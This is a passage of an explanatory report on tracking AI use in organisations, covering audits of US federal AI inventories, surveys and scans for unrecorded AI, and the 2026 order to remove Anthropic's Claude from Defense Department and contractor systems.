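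Friedman and Leiserson also note that many of the largest commercial providers treat their training data and their models' ancestry as trade secrets, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. Their memo recommends keeping the fields and marking them as unknown or withheld. Secrecy is a better reason for withholding datasets than for withholding a model's name, because a software vendor can say which model version it calls without revealing how anyone trained it. The vendor may still not want competitors or customers to know which model it uses. A buyer who mainly wants to find faulty models could accept missing dataset information but insist on the model's identity and parent.

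Cost is another objection. Without agreed minimum contents, suppliers may collect data that nobody uses and rearrange the same facts for each customer. Friedman and Leiserson warn that this could raise prices, slow the adoption of AI and turn the industry against any requirement. Vandendriessche and colleagues' timings suggest that automatic recording during training costs little. Getting answers from other suppliers is likely to cost much more.

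Suppliers can also object that the standards are still changing. According to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), an announcement from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the G7 list is likely to change as AI develops. Some of the proposed fields, such as a model's intended uses, still lack a shared vocabulary that would let programs compare suppliers' entries. That is a good reason to delay requiring those fields, but a weak one to delay requiring the model's name and version, which the formats can already record.

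## Audits of official AI registers

Government agencies compile their own registers of AI use cases, unlike bills of materials, which suppliers write. In the United States, a presidential order of December 2020 required federal agencies to prepare these registers, which they call inventories, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Auditors have since checked many of the entries and, in a few cases, looked for uses that agencies had left out.

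### What agencies must report

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the instructions for federal agencies' AI inventories. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to submit their inventories and until 28 January 2026 to publish them. Agencies had to include AI they were still developing or testing, AI embedded in other systems, and AI that a contractor had built or bought for them. They also had to report each use once more after ending it. An agency that was unsure about a use was supposed to include it.

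The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. They may also withhold an entry from the public version if the law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment.

Another exception affects embedded models more. OMB lists 20 everyday uses that an agency can report once for all its offices, including drafting documents, summarising reports, writing code and using the AI tools in word processors. OMB considers it "impracticable" to demand a separate entry for every piece of commercial software with AI in it, which is probably right, but the exception will cover many of the models built into other products. An agency must still report a use individually if it is "high-impact", which broadly means that the AI's output is a principal basis for a consequential decision.

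The form for individual entries has 32 fields. The first 23 include the purpose, expected benefits, outputs, stage of development, vendor and use of personal data. The other nine apply only to high-impact uses that are fully deployed, and cover safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals. The form has no field for a model's name or version.

### How the count has grown

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest total as 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, reports an increase of only 69%. Both use the same total for 2025 but different totals for 2024. The 69% is measured from the 2,133 uses in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) as of 23 January 2025. The figure of 1,757 probably came from an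 earlier version, perhaps the one dated 16 December 2024 on *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), a page run by the CIO Council, the committee of agencies' chief information officers. If so, the first growth figure is about half as large again as the second because its starting count left out late submissions.

Changes in reporting also make the growth hard to interpret. NASA listed 390 uses in fiscal year 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a spokeswoman said that NASA's actual use of AI had not changed much in the last period, but that the agency had begun to include research projects it had previously left out. NASA's increase of 407 entries makes up more than a quarter of the government's total increase since January 2025.

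Actual use probably grew as well. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that reported uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 571 to 1,110. GAO is the congressional audit office from the Y2K years, now called the Government Accountability Office. The figure of 3,611 is still not a count of AI systems at work in the government, because about 9% of the uses had already ended, and among those whose stage Brookings could determine, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet started.

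### Errors in the entries

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the broadest audit of these inventories. It covered 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had reported a total of 1,241 AI uses for fiscal year 2022. The auditors compared each entry with the official instructions, ran electronic tests for blanks and duplicates, and asked agency officials about the results. Five agencies had filled in every entry completely, while the other 15 had gaps or errors in theirs.

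| Problem | Extent among the 1,241 entries |
|---|---|
| No stage of development | 346 entries |
| A stage that was not one of the permitted answers | 151 entries |
| Research that the instructions excluded | 277 entries at nine agencies |
| Not AI after all | At least 15 entries, at two agencies |
| Same name and summary as another entry | At least 8 entries |

The 346 blanks matter more than the other problems, because without a stage of development nobody can tell whether a system is already making decisions or is only planned. Listing the 277 research projects broke the rules, but the entries are still useful to someone searching for AI. The form itself caused some of the odd answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage because, its officials explained, none of the choices fitted and there was no option for "other".

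GAO told all 15 agencies to correct their inventories, but the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with updates from 2024, still showed most of the report's recommendations as open. The Department of Homeland Security had submitted its next inventory as proof of improvement, but the auditors found gaps in that one too. In September 2025, GAO was still waiting for Veterans Affairs to act on its recommendation.

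The gaps in the newest inventories are more important. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had to publish their inventories more than two months before the 3 April 2026 deadline for putting those safeguards in place, so some information may have been missing because the safeguards weren't in place yet. FedScoop reported that several agencies added detail around the April deadline.

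Like the Air Force's Y2K rankings, the high-impact label brings extra duties. Brookings matched more than a thousand uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. About 85% of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 kept an equivalent label in 2025, but 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The Trump administration had narrowed the definition between the two inventories, so the agencies may have been following the new rule. An outsider can't tell from the entries, because when a clerk nearly always accepts an AI system's suggestion, an agency could describe either the suggestion or the clerk's judgment as the principal basis.

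Brookings had to match AI uses by agency and name because some agencies do not keep the identification numbers that OMB requires. If an agency renames a use, an outsider may count the same system as both retired and new.

### Uses that nobody had listed

All of these checks start from the registers' existing entries, so they provide little evidence about coverage. In the 2023 audit, for example, the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small companies with loans and contracts, was one of three agencies that reported having no AI uses. In May 2026, GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* revealed that the SBA had adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Officials had missed it because they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

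The SBA introduced a central submission form in 2024 and compiled an internal list of 21 uses at various stages of adoption. The agency promised on its website to publish an inventory by that December, but did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether they had sent the list to OMB, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left. The SBA published its first inventory on 12 March 2026. It listed seven uses with operational dates in 2025, although officials said that all seven were still in early development and that a pause on AI use remained in force. The agency had earlier made the opposite error by leaving out a system that was running.

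GAO looked harder for missing uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it checked the IRS's internal inventory for blanks and inconsistent dates, as in 2023. It also searched other documents for signs of AI that was not on the list, then interviewed the officials responsible.

The inventory had 126 active uses in June 2025, and 62 of the entries had at least one fault. Over a quarter did not state the expected benefit, nearly 10% omitted the status or stage, and at least 10% left out a unit involved in the work. An unstated benefit is mainly a problem for somebody deciding whether the project is worth its cost, but an unlisted unit is worse in an emergency because it may be the one that has to switch the system off.

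GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what one entry should contain. The IRS had built a tool to help choose tax returns to audit for research, and two other units had begun using it to choose audits for suspected noncompliance. The IRS kept all three uses in a single entry because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks to taxpayers could differ. GAO has the better case for routine oversight, but a single entry would be enough for finding a faulty model if it named all three units.

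Most of the missing uses came from suppliers. The IRS pays ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, and the officials in charge of the contract did not know that ID.me used AI. The Criminal Investigation unit had several AI tools, also from contractors, that gather online information to build cases. Its officials said that OMB's earlier instructions had been unclear about commercial tools, and that they might also have left these tools out to avoid revealing sensitive information. They planned to add seven uses, and the IRS had begun to add two for ID.me.

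With those nine omissions, the 126 entries give a coverage of at most 93%, because GAO had followed up leads rather than searched a random sample of offices. A procurement official said that the IRS had not examined thousands of contracting documents for AI. A keyword search would help, though contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. The IRS already owned software with an AI function for searching the full text of contracts, and had listed it in the inventory, but as of May 2025 procurement officials had no plans to use it to look for AI in contracts.

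GAO's dates also give a rough estimate of how much the IRS's first inventory missed. In August 2022 the IRS listed 10 AI uses. Its later records contain another 43 that it had started before then but did not enter until 2023 or later. If all 53 belonged on the list, the first inventory covered 19% of them. The true share may be higher, because the rules about what to include changed and some of the 43 may have been exempt from the first list, which was for public reporting. Any uses still unrecorded in 2025 would lower it.

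Some entries still arrived very late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system that looks for possible insider threats among people who use its computers, but the system did not appear in the inventory until June 2025, 31 months later. Most of the Claude versions that Anthropic retired in 2026 had lasted less than half that time.

Staff cuts made checking harder. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025, and the inventory team decided to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. GAO wanted stricter controls, such as compulsory fields, but the team replied that it preferred a partial entry to none. That is a sensible choice for tracing a faulty model, because even a partial entry gives an investigator someone to call. Compulsory fields could also reduce coverage if busy staff delayed entries until they had all the answers.

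In December 2024 the IRS listed 107 AI uses in its internal inventory and 49 in its public one. Agencies can have good reasons for such differences, but a researcher who counts only published entries will underestimate how many uses the agency knows about.

Agencies had trouble tracking outside systems before the inventories existed. GAO's 2023 report cites a June 2021 review, which found that 20 agencies with law-enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems. Some of these systems belonged to states, local governments or private organisations, and most agencies did not track which of those they used. GAO told 13 agencies to start tracking them. Ten had done so by November 2023, so agencies can track outside systems when asked about one specific technology.

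The Defense Department is exempt from the federal requirement to inventory AI, but has tried to build an inventory anyway. In March 2022 GAO found that the department had no high-level plan to address the limitations of its attempts. The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, but had not fully carried them out by November 2023. It later had to find and remove Claude across its systems.

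In principle, outsiders can look for AI uses missing from a register without an agency's help. *The Clearinghouse Project* (Lee, 2025) describes a university team that gathers federal AI uses from official inventories, government websites and 32 news outlets. Language models screened 12,441 news articles and 2,074 government web pages. Two rounds of filtering left 122 articles and 57 pages that seemed to describe a real federal use of AI. The team also built a program to recognise when two descriptions refer to the same use.

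Lee does not report how many of the uses described in those 179 items were missing from the inventories. That count would give the best available estimate of coverage for the government as a whole. For example, if the items described 150 different uses that agencies should have listed, and 105 were in the inventories, coverage of publicly reported uses would be 70%. Coverage of all uses would probably be lower, because journalists and press officers tend to write about large projects, which agencies are also more likely to remember to list.

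### Searching the inventories for one model

OMB's form asks for the vendor's name, which could help identify the federal uses that run on a particular model, but many agencies leave it out. AI Analytics' *Federal AI inventory · Companion register*, which extracts data from OMB's file, found an entry in the vendor field for 115 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 26%. Some of the other 330 may be in-house systems with no vendor to name. Even a complete vendor field would often name the company that sold the product rather than the one that made the model.

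Real entries vary a great deal. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* searched the 2025 disclosures of 20 agencies for Claude after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using it. NASA's inventory contained two chatbots, one a pilot and the other still planned, and listed the model for both as Sonnet 3.5, although the form had no question about the model. That name does not quite identify the exact version, because Anthropic released two models under it in 2024.

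Veterans Affairs listed a tool that helps its security staff review possible incidents. The entry named the supplier as Andesite AI and added that the tool used "AWS Bedrock (via Claude Sonnet)". This identified the supplier, the cloud service and the model family, though not the version. If Veterans Affairs had given only the supplier's name, as the form allowed, a search for Claude would have missed the tool.

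About 100 Treasury engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code, according to a spokesman, but the department's disclosure did not mention Claude, so a search would have missed the Treasury's use. This may not have broken the rules, because writing code is one of the 20 everyday uses, which the Treasury could have reported collectively without describing each tool. The exemption keeps the paperwork manageable, but it also leaves out some of the models that are easiest to trace, since the Treasury presumably had accounts and bills for them.

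A few agencies have published their lists of everyday AI uses with product names. *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) covers the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a small agency that decides disputes over workplace safety penalties. It lists "Microsoft 365 apps" and between 1 and 100 users for editing images and other public affairs materials, but has no column for the model. The National Archives (NARA) has a more informative entry for office productivity tools, which records that the agency is adding Google Gemini to its Google Workspace programs. But Gemini is a family of models, so the name doesn't identify a specific version.

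FedScoop found mentions of Claude or Anthropic in about half of the 20 disclosures and said this was almost certainly an undercount. Government Executive counted 25 mentions of Claude in the whole 2025 inventory and 102 uses of some version of Microsoft's Copilot. Both counts are best read as minimums, and the Copilot count does not show which company's models Copilot was using.

OMB could add fields for the model's name and version. Agencies could fill them in for systems they run and models they call directly, but would depend on suppliers for the details of purchased products. Versions also change too quickly for a yearly list. If one entry in 14 goes out of date each month, as in the earlier estimate for Claude, 12 out of 14 will list a retired version by the time the next inventory is due. OMB encourages agencies to update their public inventories during the year but usually does not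 require it. It might be more practical to record who can find out the current version, and how quickly.

The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 AI uses in 2025, more than any other agency. When it had to stop using Claude, it immediately shut off general access for staff. It then told its divisions' chief information officers to start contingency planning for other systems that might rely on Anthropic's technology. According to an internal email that FedScoop obtained, the planning should focus on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives".

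## Surveys and scans for unrecorded AI

GAO's search for unrecorded AI uses at the IRS covered only one agency. Researchers and security companies have tried to estimate unrecorded use more widely by surveying staff and managers, monitoring networks and accounts, and scanning the public internet for computers that run models.

### Asking staff

A survey published in 2025 by KPMG and the University of Melbourne covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, according to Silicon Canals. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that 58% of employees in the survey regularly used AI for work, and that more of them used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). It also reports that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

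None of these percentages measures unrecorded use. An employee can break a policy by pasting a client's file into an approved chatbot that is in the inventory. Someone who doesn't tell a manager that AI drafted a memo may have used the company's subscription. The 70% figure comes closest, because a free account leaves no invoice, but some employers allow free tools and list them.

Atlassian, which sells workplace software, reports almost the opposite about secrecy, with nearly 80% of office workers saying they are entirely open about AI with managers and colleagues. Both results could be right if many people are usually open but have kept quiet at some point. Faulty memory can also make survey answers inaccurate. Indeemo's *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI* cites a 2021 analysis by Parry and colleagues that found only a moderate correlation between people's reports of their digital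 media use and logs of that use.

Staff also can't report a model they don't know about. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which uses the European Working Conditions Survey, acknowledges that workers will not report AI in background processes. It found a correlation of 0.86 between workers' answers and the share of businesses that reported using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country. This is good evidence of which industries use more AI, but little evidence of how much AI use workers reported, because the correlation would be just as high if workers everywhere had reported only half of their use.

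Smaller studies are better at explaining why people hide their AI use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) interviewed blind and low-vision software professionals, including eight whose employers banned generative AI. Some of the eight admitted using it secretly, and three participants described using a personal laptop to avoid trouble. Another participant, whose colleagues sometimes report to them, had "turned a blind eye" to such use. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* analysed physicians' written answers about unauthorised tools. The physicians used these tools for clinical decisions as well as paperwork, mainly because their employers offered no approved alternative. Neither study can show how common unauthorised use is, but an auditor could start with departments that have a ban or no approved tool.

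### Asking managers

The most quoted figure about managers comes from Harness, which sells security software. VentureBeat reported that 62% of the 500 security practitioners Harness surveyed in the United States, Britain, France and Germany said they had no way to tell where language models were in use in their organisation. Harness benefits if companies worry about this, and the question is vague. A security officer with a complete list of company accounts but no way to detect personal ones could truthfully answer either way. The other 38% may be overconfident, like the IRS officials who managed the ID.me contract without knowing that ID.me used AI.

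Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study which found that 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees in over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. A company with five such employees counts the same as one with 5,000, so the 90% figure does not measure how much work is done through personal accounts. Fortune adds that senior executives often cannot see this use, which is a reason to doubt their estimates of it.

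### Watching traffic and accounts

Network monitoring doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. *DPMon* (2025) describes a typical system on a university campus with about 21,000 students and staff. The router that connects the campus to the internet sends a copy of all traffic to a monitoring computer. For each encrypted connection, this computer records the amount of data, the timing and the name of the site, which the user's machine sends at the start. The study was not about AI, but such a record would show that somebody had connected to a model provider. It would not include the prompt or the model version.

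A network log misses most AI inside purchased software. When a clerk uses claims software that calls a hosted model, the clerk's computer connects to the software supplier, whose servers then call the model, so the customer's log shows only the supplier's address. The log also misses AI used on a phone over a mobile network and models that run entirely on a laptop.

Most of the figures on which accounts people use for AI come from companies that sell monitoring tools. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a monitoring company that Akamai bought. Among LayerX's customers, 47.1% of AI conversations took place through personal identities. The rest used company email addresses, but 14.4% of those were on personal subscriptions instead of a business licence. About 55% of all conversations therefore took place outside a business licence (47.1% + 14.4% of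 52.9%). This percentage may not apply elsewhere, because organisations that buy monitoring may have more unrecorded use than others, or may control it better.

A personal account can also contain private conversations. In an analysis of 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions, Harmonic Security, another seller, reported that employees used personal accounts for work 64.5% of the time, and that 45.6% of personal activity took place on plans their employers paid for (Salivio, 2026, *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study*). The type of account is therefore only a rough guide to whether a conversation belongs in an inventory.

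Akamai's data also show how much coverage depends on whether an organisation counts conversations or applications. The four most popular AI applications each reached more than 20% of staff on average, but those ranked below tenth each reached less than 5%. A list of the ten most popular would probably cover most conversations but leave out most applications.

The best non-commercial evidence comes from approved tools, where an organisation holds the full record. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* analysed 30,503 conversations over 11 months, 98% of them from staff who were not clinicians. More than half involved writing emails and documents, but 5.9% involved clinical decisions. The hospital knew about the tool, but a register that listed it as an office assistant would not have shown its clinical use. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) used a much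 larger set of records from OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, including over 17 million messages from more than 1,500 organisations. Employers bought these accounts, so the study can't show how much the same employees used personal ones.

### Looking on the computer itself

Canale and Soulis built a program that looks for AI agents on Windows computers. It checks which services each program is connected to, whether the program also runs commands, and what settings and software the computer has. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, and repeated the test five times.

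An agent typically stays connected to a remote service while running commands, but so does much ordinary software, so behaviour alone was not enough to identify agents. For comparison, the researchers made "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a service without AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. The new detector, which also identified the remote service, flagged no twins and, in most runs, found every agent.

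The detector's main weakness was timing. Some model providers share internet addresses with unrelated sites, and the detector can tell them apart only while Windows keeps the looked-up name in its cache, which is one to five minutes. A single scan had about a one-in-three chance of finding an agent that worked intermittently. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would find such an agent about 96% of the time (1 − (2/3)^8). The detector would probably miss a script that runs for two minutes once a month. It also missed agents that connected through an undeclared relay. The test was too small to give a detection rate for real offices.

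### Scanning the public internet

Anyone can look for model servers that are open to the internet without the permission of the organisation running them. Most scans look for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it does not require a password. A scanner sends a request to many addresses and records which ones reply as Ollama would. It can then request a list of the installed models.

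*Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes one such list. It gives the name, size, hash and compression method of two models, which is far more detail than most entries in the federal registers give. One of the models is an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1, but its field for the parent model is empty.

Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers differ more than sixteenfold. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) each count the servers visible at one time, while SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* counts all those its scans found over 293 days. *OllamaDrama*, by Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), cites two more counts.

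| Source | Period | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, without suspected decoys | One day, September 2025 | 10,600 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, cited by Elzer and colleagues | 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, cited by Elzer and colleagues | Total over 362 days | 152,137 |
| Hou and colleagues, from the search engine FOFA | As of 20 April 2025 | 155,423 |
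| SentinelOne | Total over 293 days | 175,108 |

Much of the difference comes from how long each count ran. Of the servers SentinelOne found, 36% appeared only once. Home internet connections often change address, so a long count may also include the same machine several times. FOFA's high figure is harder to explain, though FOFA is a search engine and may keep listing servers that have gone offline.

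Some of the servers are decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers. Censys removed about half of its original 21,100 machines because each offered so many services that it was probably a decoy. Of the 10,600 it kept, only about 1,500 responded to a test prompt. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys, which were listed as having Llama, Qwen and Mistral models but had no model.

Broader counts can include services that don't use AI. Hou and colleagues found 320,102 public services across 15 programs, but 24,531 of these were copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that people often use without any AI model. Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Exposure is growing, but it could grow even if organisations recorded every server.

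None of these scans compared its results with an organisation's inventory, and doing so would be difficult. SentinelOne could not classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of servers, depending on the method. An address that belongs to Amazon does not identify the customer using the server.

Scans also miss servers that their owners have set up safely. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which scanned for MCP servers (servers that give AI agents access to tools), says it may have missed those behind firewalls or on private networks. An organisation can find some of these by scanning its own network from the inside, but it would have to scan often. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 41.6% of MCP servers disappeared between scans about three days apart.

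### Estimating what two lists both miss

An organisation with two independent lists of its uses of AI can estimate how many uses are on neither. Suppose its purchasing records contain 120 uses and its network logs contain 90, with 60 in both. The organisation knows of 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 uses.

Purchasing records list 120 uses, including 60 of the 90 in the network logs, or two-thirds. If they also contain two-thirds of all uses, the total is 120 ÷ (2/3), or 180. The two lists together contain 150 uses, or 83% of that total, so about 30 uses are on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

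The calculation assumes that a use on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. For AI this is usually wrong. A tool that the whole company uses has a contract and produces plenty of traffic, while an employee's occasional use of a free account may leave almost no trace in either place. The following organisation would have exactly the same two lists, but 250 uses instead of 180:

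| | Official tools | Informal uses | All uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| In purchasing records | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| In network logs | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| In both | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Two-list estimate | 100 | 150 | 180 |

The estimate for all uses is too low because the official tools make up most of the overlap, which makes purchasing records look more complete than they are for informal uses. True coverage is 150/250, or 60%. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for informal uses depends on an overlap of only six. If the overlap were four, the estimate would be 225, and if it were eight, about 113.

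Separate calculations can't account for uses that neither list could contain. If staff had another 100 uses on their own phones, through free accounts, both lists and the estimate would stay the same. The organisation would need a third source, such as an anonymous survey that asks which tools people use and for what.

Missed matches push the estimate the other way, upward. Purchasing records list contracts and network logs list internet addresses, so somebody has to work out which entries refer to the same use. If 10 of the 60 shared uses went unmatched, the estimate would rise from 180 to 216 (120 × 90 / 50) with no change in actual use.

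## A forced search: removing Claude from the US military's systems

Surveys and scans can suggest how much AI an organisation has failed to record, but not how quickly it could find one provider's models in an emergency. In February 2026 the US government ordered the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and its contractors to remove Claude. The order created a natural experiment on inventories, meaning an event that resembles a trial but that researchers did not control.

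### The dispute and the court cases

Anthropic insisted on contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. The department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its product may support. On 27 February, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a risk to the military's supply chain.

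Hegseth made that designation under two laws, and courts have since ruled differently on the two. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views.

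On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, as Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant the request. The removal went ahead during the litigation.

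### The timetable

Axios' *Scoop* reported that the department asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin on 25 February, before any ban, how much they relied on Claude, and that it planned to ask all its traditional major contractors. A spokesperson for Boeing's defence division told Axios that the division had no active contracts with Anthropic. That does not rule out use of Claude, because a company can use it through a cloud reseller, or inside software it has bought, without a contract with Anthropic. Lockheed confirmed only that the department had been in touch.

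Two days later Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reproduces his post. The government later narrowed the ban to Anthropic's products on defence contracts. A contractor could then keep Claude for its civilian customers, which made the ban less burdensome but the search harder in one respect, because somebody now had to know whether an engineer had used Claude on a particular contract, not just whether the company had it.

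Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, put the announcement into effect with a memo on 6 March. She gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and gave contractors the same time to stop using them on defence work (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) adds that commanders had to prioritise systems that supported critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance by 2 September, the end of the 180 days.

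Davies also allowed exemptions, which only she could grant, for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. The unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". None of the press accounts gives the number of requests she received or granted, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the military was still using Claude with permission.

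On 2 April Davies signed a second memo. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found it almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The second memo also restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September.

Each level of the military then wrote its own order. Although the Air Force's order was less than a page long, the service did not issue it until 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which develops technology for the service, sent a formal notice to its contractors on 9 July. It told them to search all their systems for Anthropic's products, report what they found by 1 August, and remove everything by 1 September. The laboratory wanted the remaining four weeks for paperwork and contract changes.

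By 9 July, 98 of the 180 days had passed. A contractor that first heard of the ban from this notice had 23 days to search for Claude and another 31 to remove what it found. Some had certainly heard earlier, since the laboratory told companies to disregard the notice if they had already replied. The notice's dates are still the most informative in the timetable, because they are the only reported ones that set separate deadlines for finding Claude and removing it.

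### How the duty reached suppliers

According to the appeals court's opinion, the law behind the surviving designation lets an agency bar subcontracts as well as contracts. A large contractor and its suppliers therefore all had to worry about their own suppliers.

In April, General Atomics (2026), a defence company, sent its suppliers a three-paragraph letter that shows how this worked. The company told them to read Davies's memo, review all their orders from General Atomics and take whatever measures they needed to comply. It said it might later ask them to confirm compliance, and would then want quick and accurate answers. It did not ask them to list the products in which they had found Claude, or explain how to look for it.

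The letter also gave suppliers "180 days" without saying when the period began. A supplier could reasonably have counted to 2 September or 29 September, or to some day in October if it started from the date of the letter. General Atomics probably worked from the March memo, because the letter described Anthropic's products as an unacceptable supply-chain risk, a phrase from that memo that Davies had dropped by April.

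Companies submitted their answers through a Microsoft-hosted web form that anyone could open. The department relied on self-reports, much as the Senate committee found most industries doing before 2000, and Breaking Defense does not mention any inspections to check them. A company that searched for three weeks and found nothing would give the same answer as one that only asked its head of IT. Reporting a use also created work, because the company then had to remove it. The legal risks of making a false statement to the government give a contractor more reason to avoid lying than to search thoroughly.

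### Why contractors could not easily certify

A company can report that it uses Claude after finding it once, but to certify that it does not, it must search all of its systems, including products made by other firms.

Direct use of Claude was easy to find. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* relays a CNBC interview with Alexander Harstrick, an investor whose firm had backed ten companies that work for the department. He said that within days of the ban, all ten had stopped or cut back their use of Claude for defence work and were replacing it. A start-up that pays Anthropic directly can look for Claude by checking its bills and asking a few dozen people. But Harstrick's account covers only the uses these companies knew about and doesn't cover what their suppliers were doing.

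The research laboratory's notice covered "products or services provided by Anthropic" and its affiliates, wherever they were. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often subcontract to one another or work as partners, so the user of an application may not know that it relies on Claude. Anthropic's models, for example, had been on by default in Microsoft's Copilot for most commercial customers since January, but a contractor could easily have recorded Copilot as a Microsoft product. To find Claude, the contractor would have had to check the administrator's settings, then do a similar check for every other program with an AI feature. If a supplier had bought the feature from another company, the contractor could only ask the supplier and wait for an answer.

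Turner also said that contractors might struggle to show that their software was free of open-source code originating from Anthropic. The Model Context Protocol, for example, began at Anthropic, so an agent that runs entirely on a Google model might include code that Anthropic's engineers wrote. A good software bill of materials would help to find such code, but it would help less with finding a hosted model, because the model is not among the program's packages.

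Code that Claude had written was the most difficult case. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that people across the department had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software. If a programmer uses it to write a program that sorts maintenance records, the result is ordinary code that runs without Claude. A bill of materials would list the packages in the program but not the tool that wrote the rest of it. Unless the programmers kept good records, a contractor has no reliable way to find such code.

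The contractor probably should not have to. The department argued in court that Anthropic's restrictions might stop Claude from doing what a commander needed during an operation. Those restrictions can't affect ordinary code that Claude helped write, because the finished program doesn't contain the model. By that reasoning, the ban should cover only workflows that send requests to Claude. But the phrase "products or services" doesn't make clear whether the code is covered, and a company that has to sign a certificate may prefer not to rely on its own reading. The department could have removed much of the uncertainty by adding a sentence that said whether such code counted.

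### Finding and replacing in the same seven months

Finding Claude on the department's classified networks was probably much easier than finding it at contractors. For most of the period before the ban, it was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks, which Anthropic had reached through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn said that Claude worked more like a chatbot placed on top of existing software and appeared only in certain tightly controlled places. There should be a security approval on record for each of those places.

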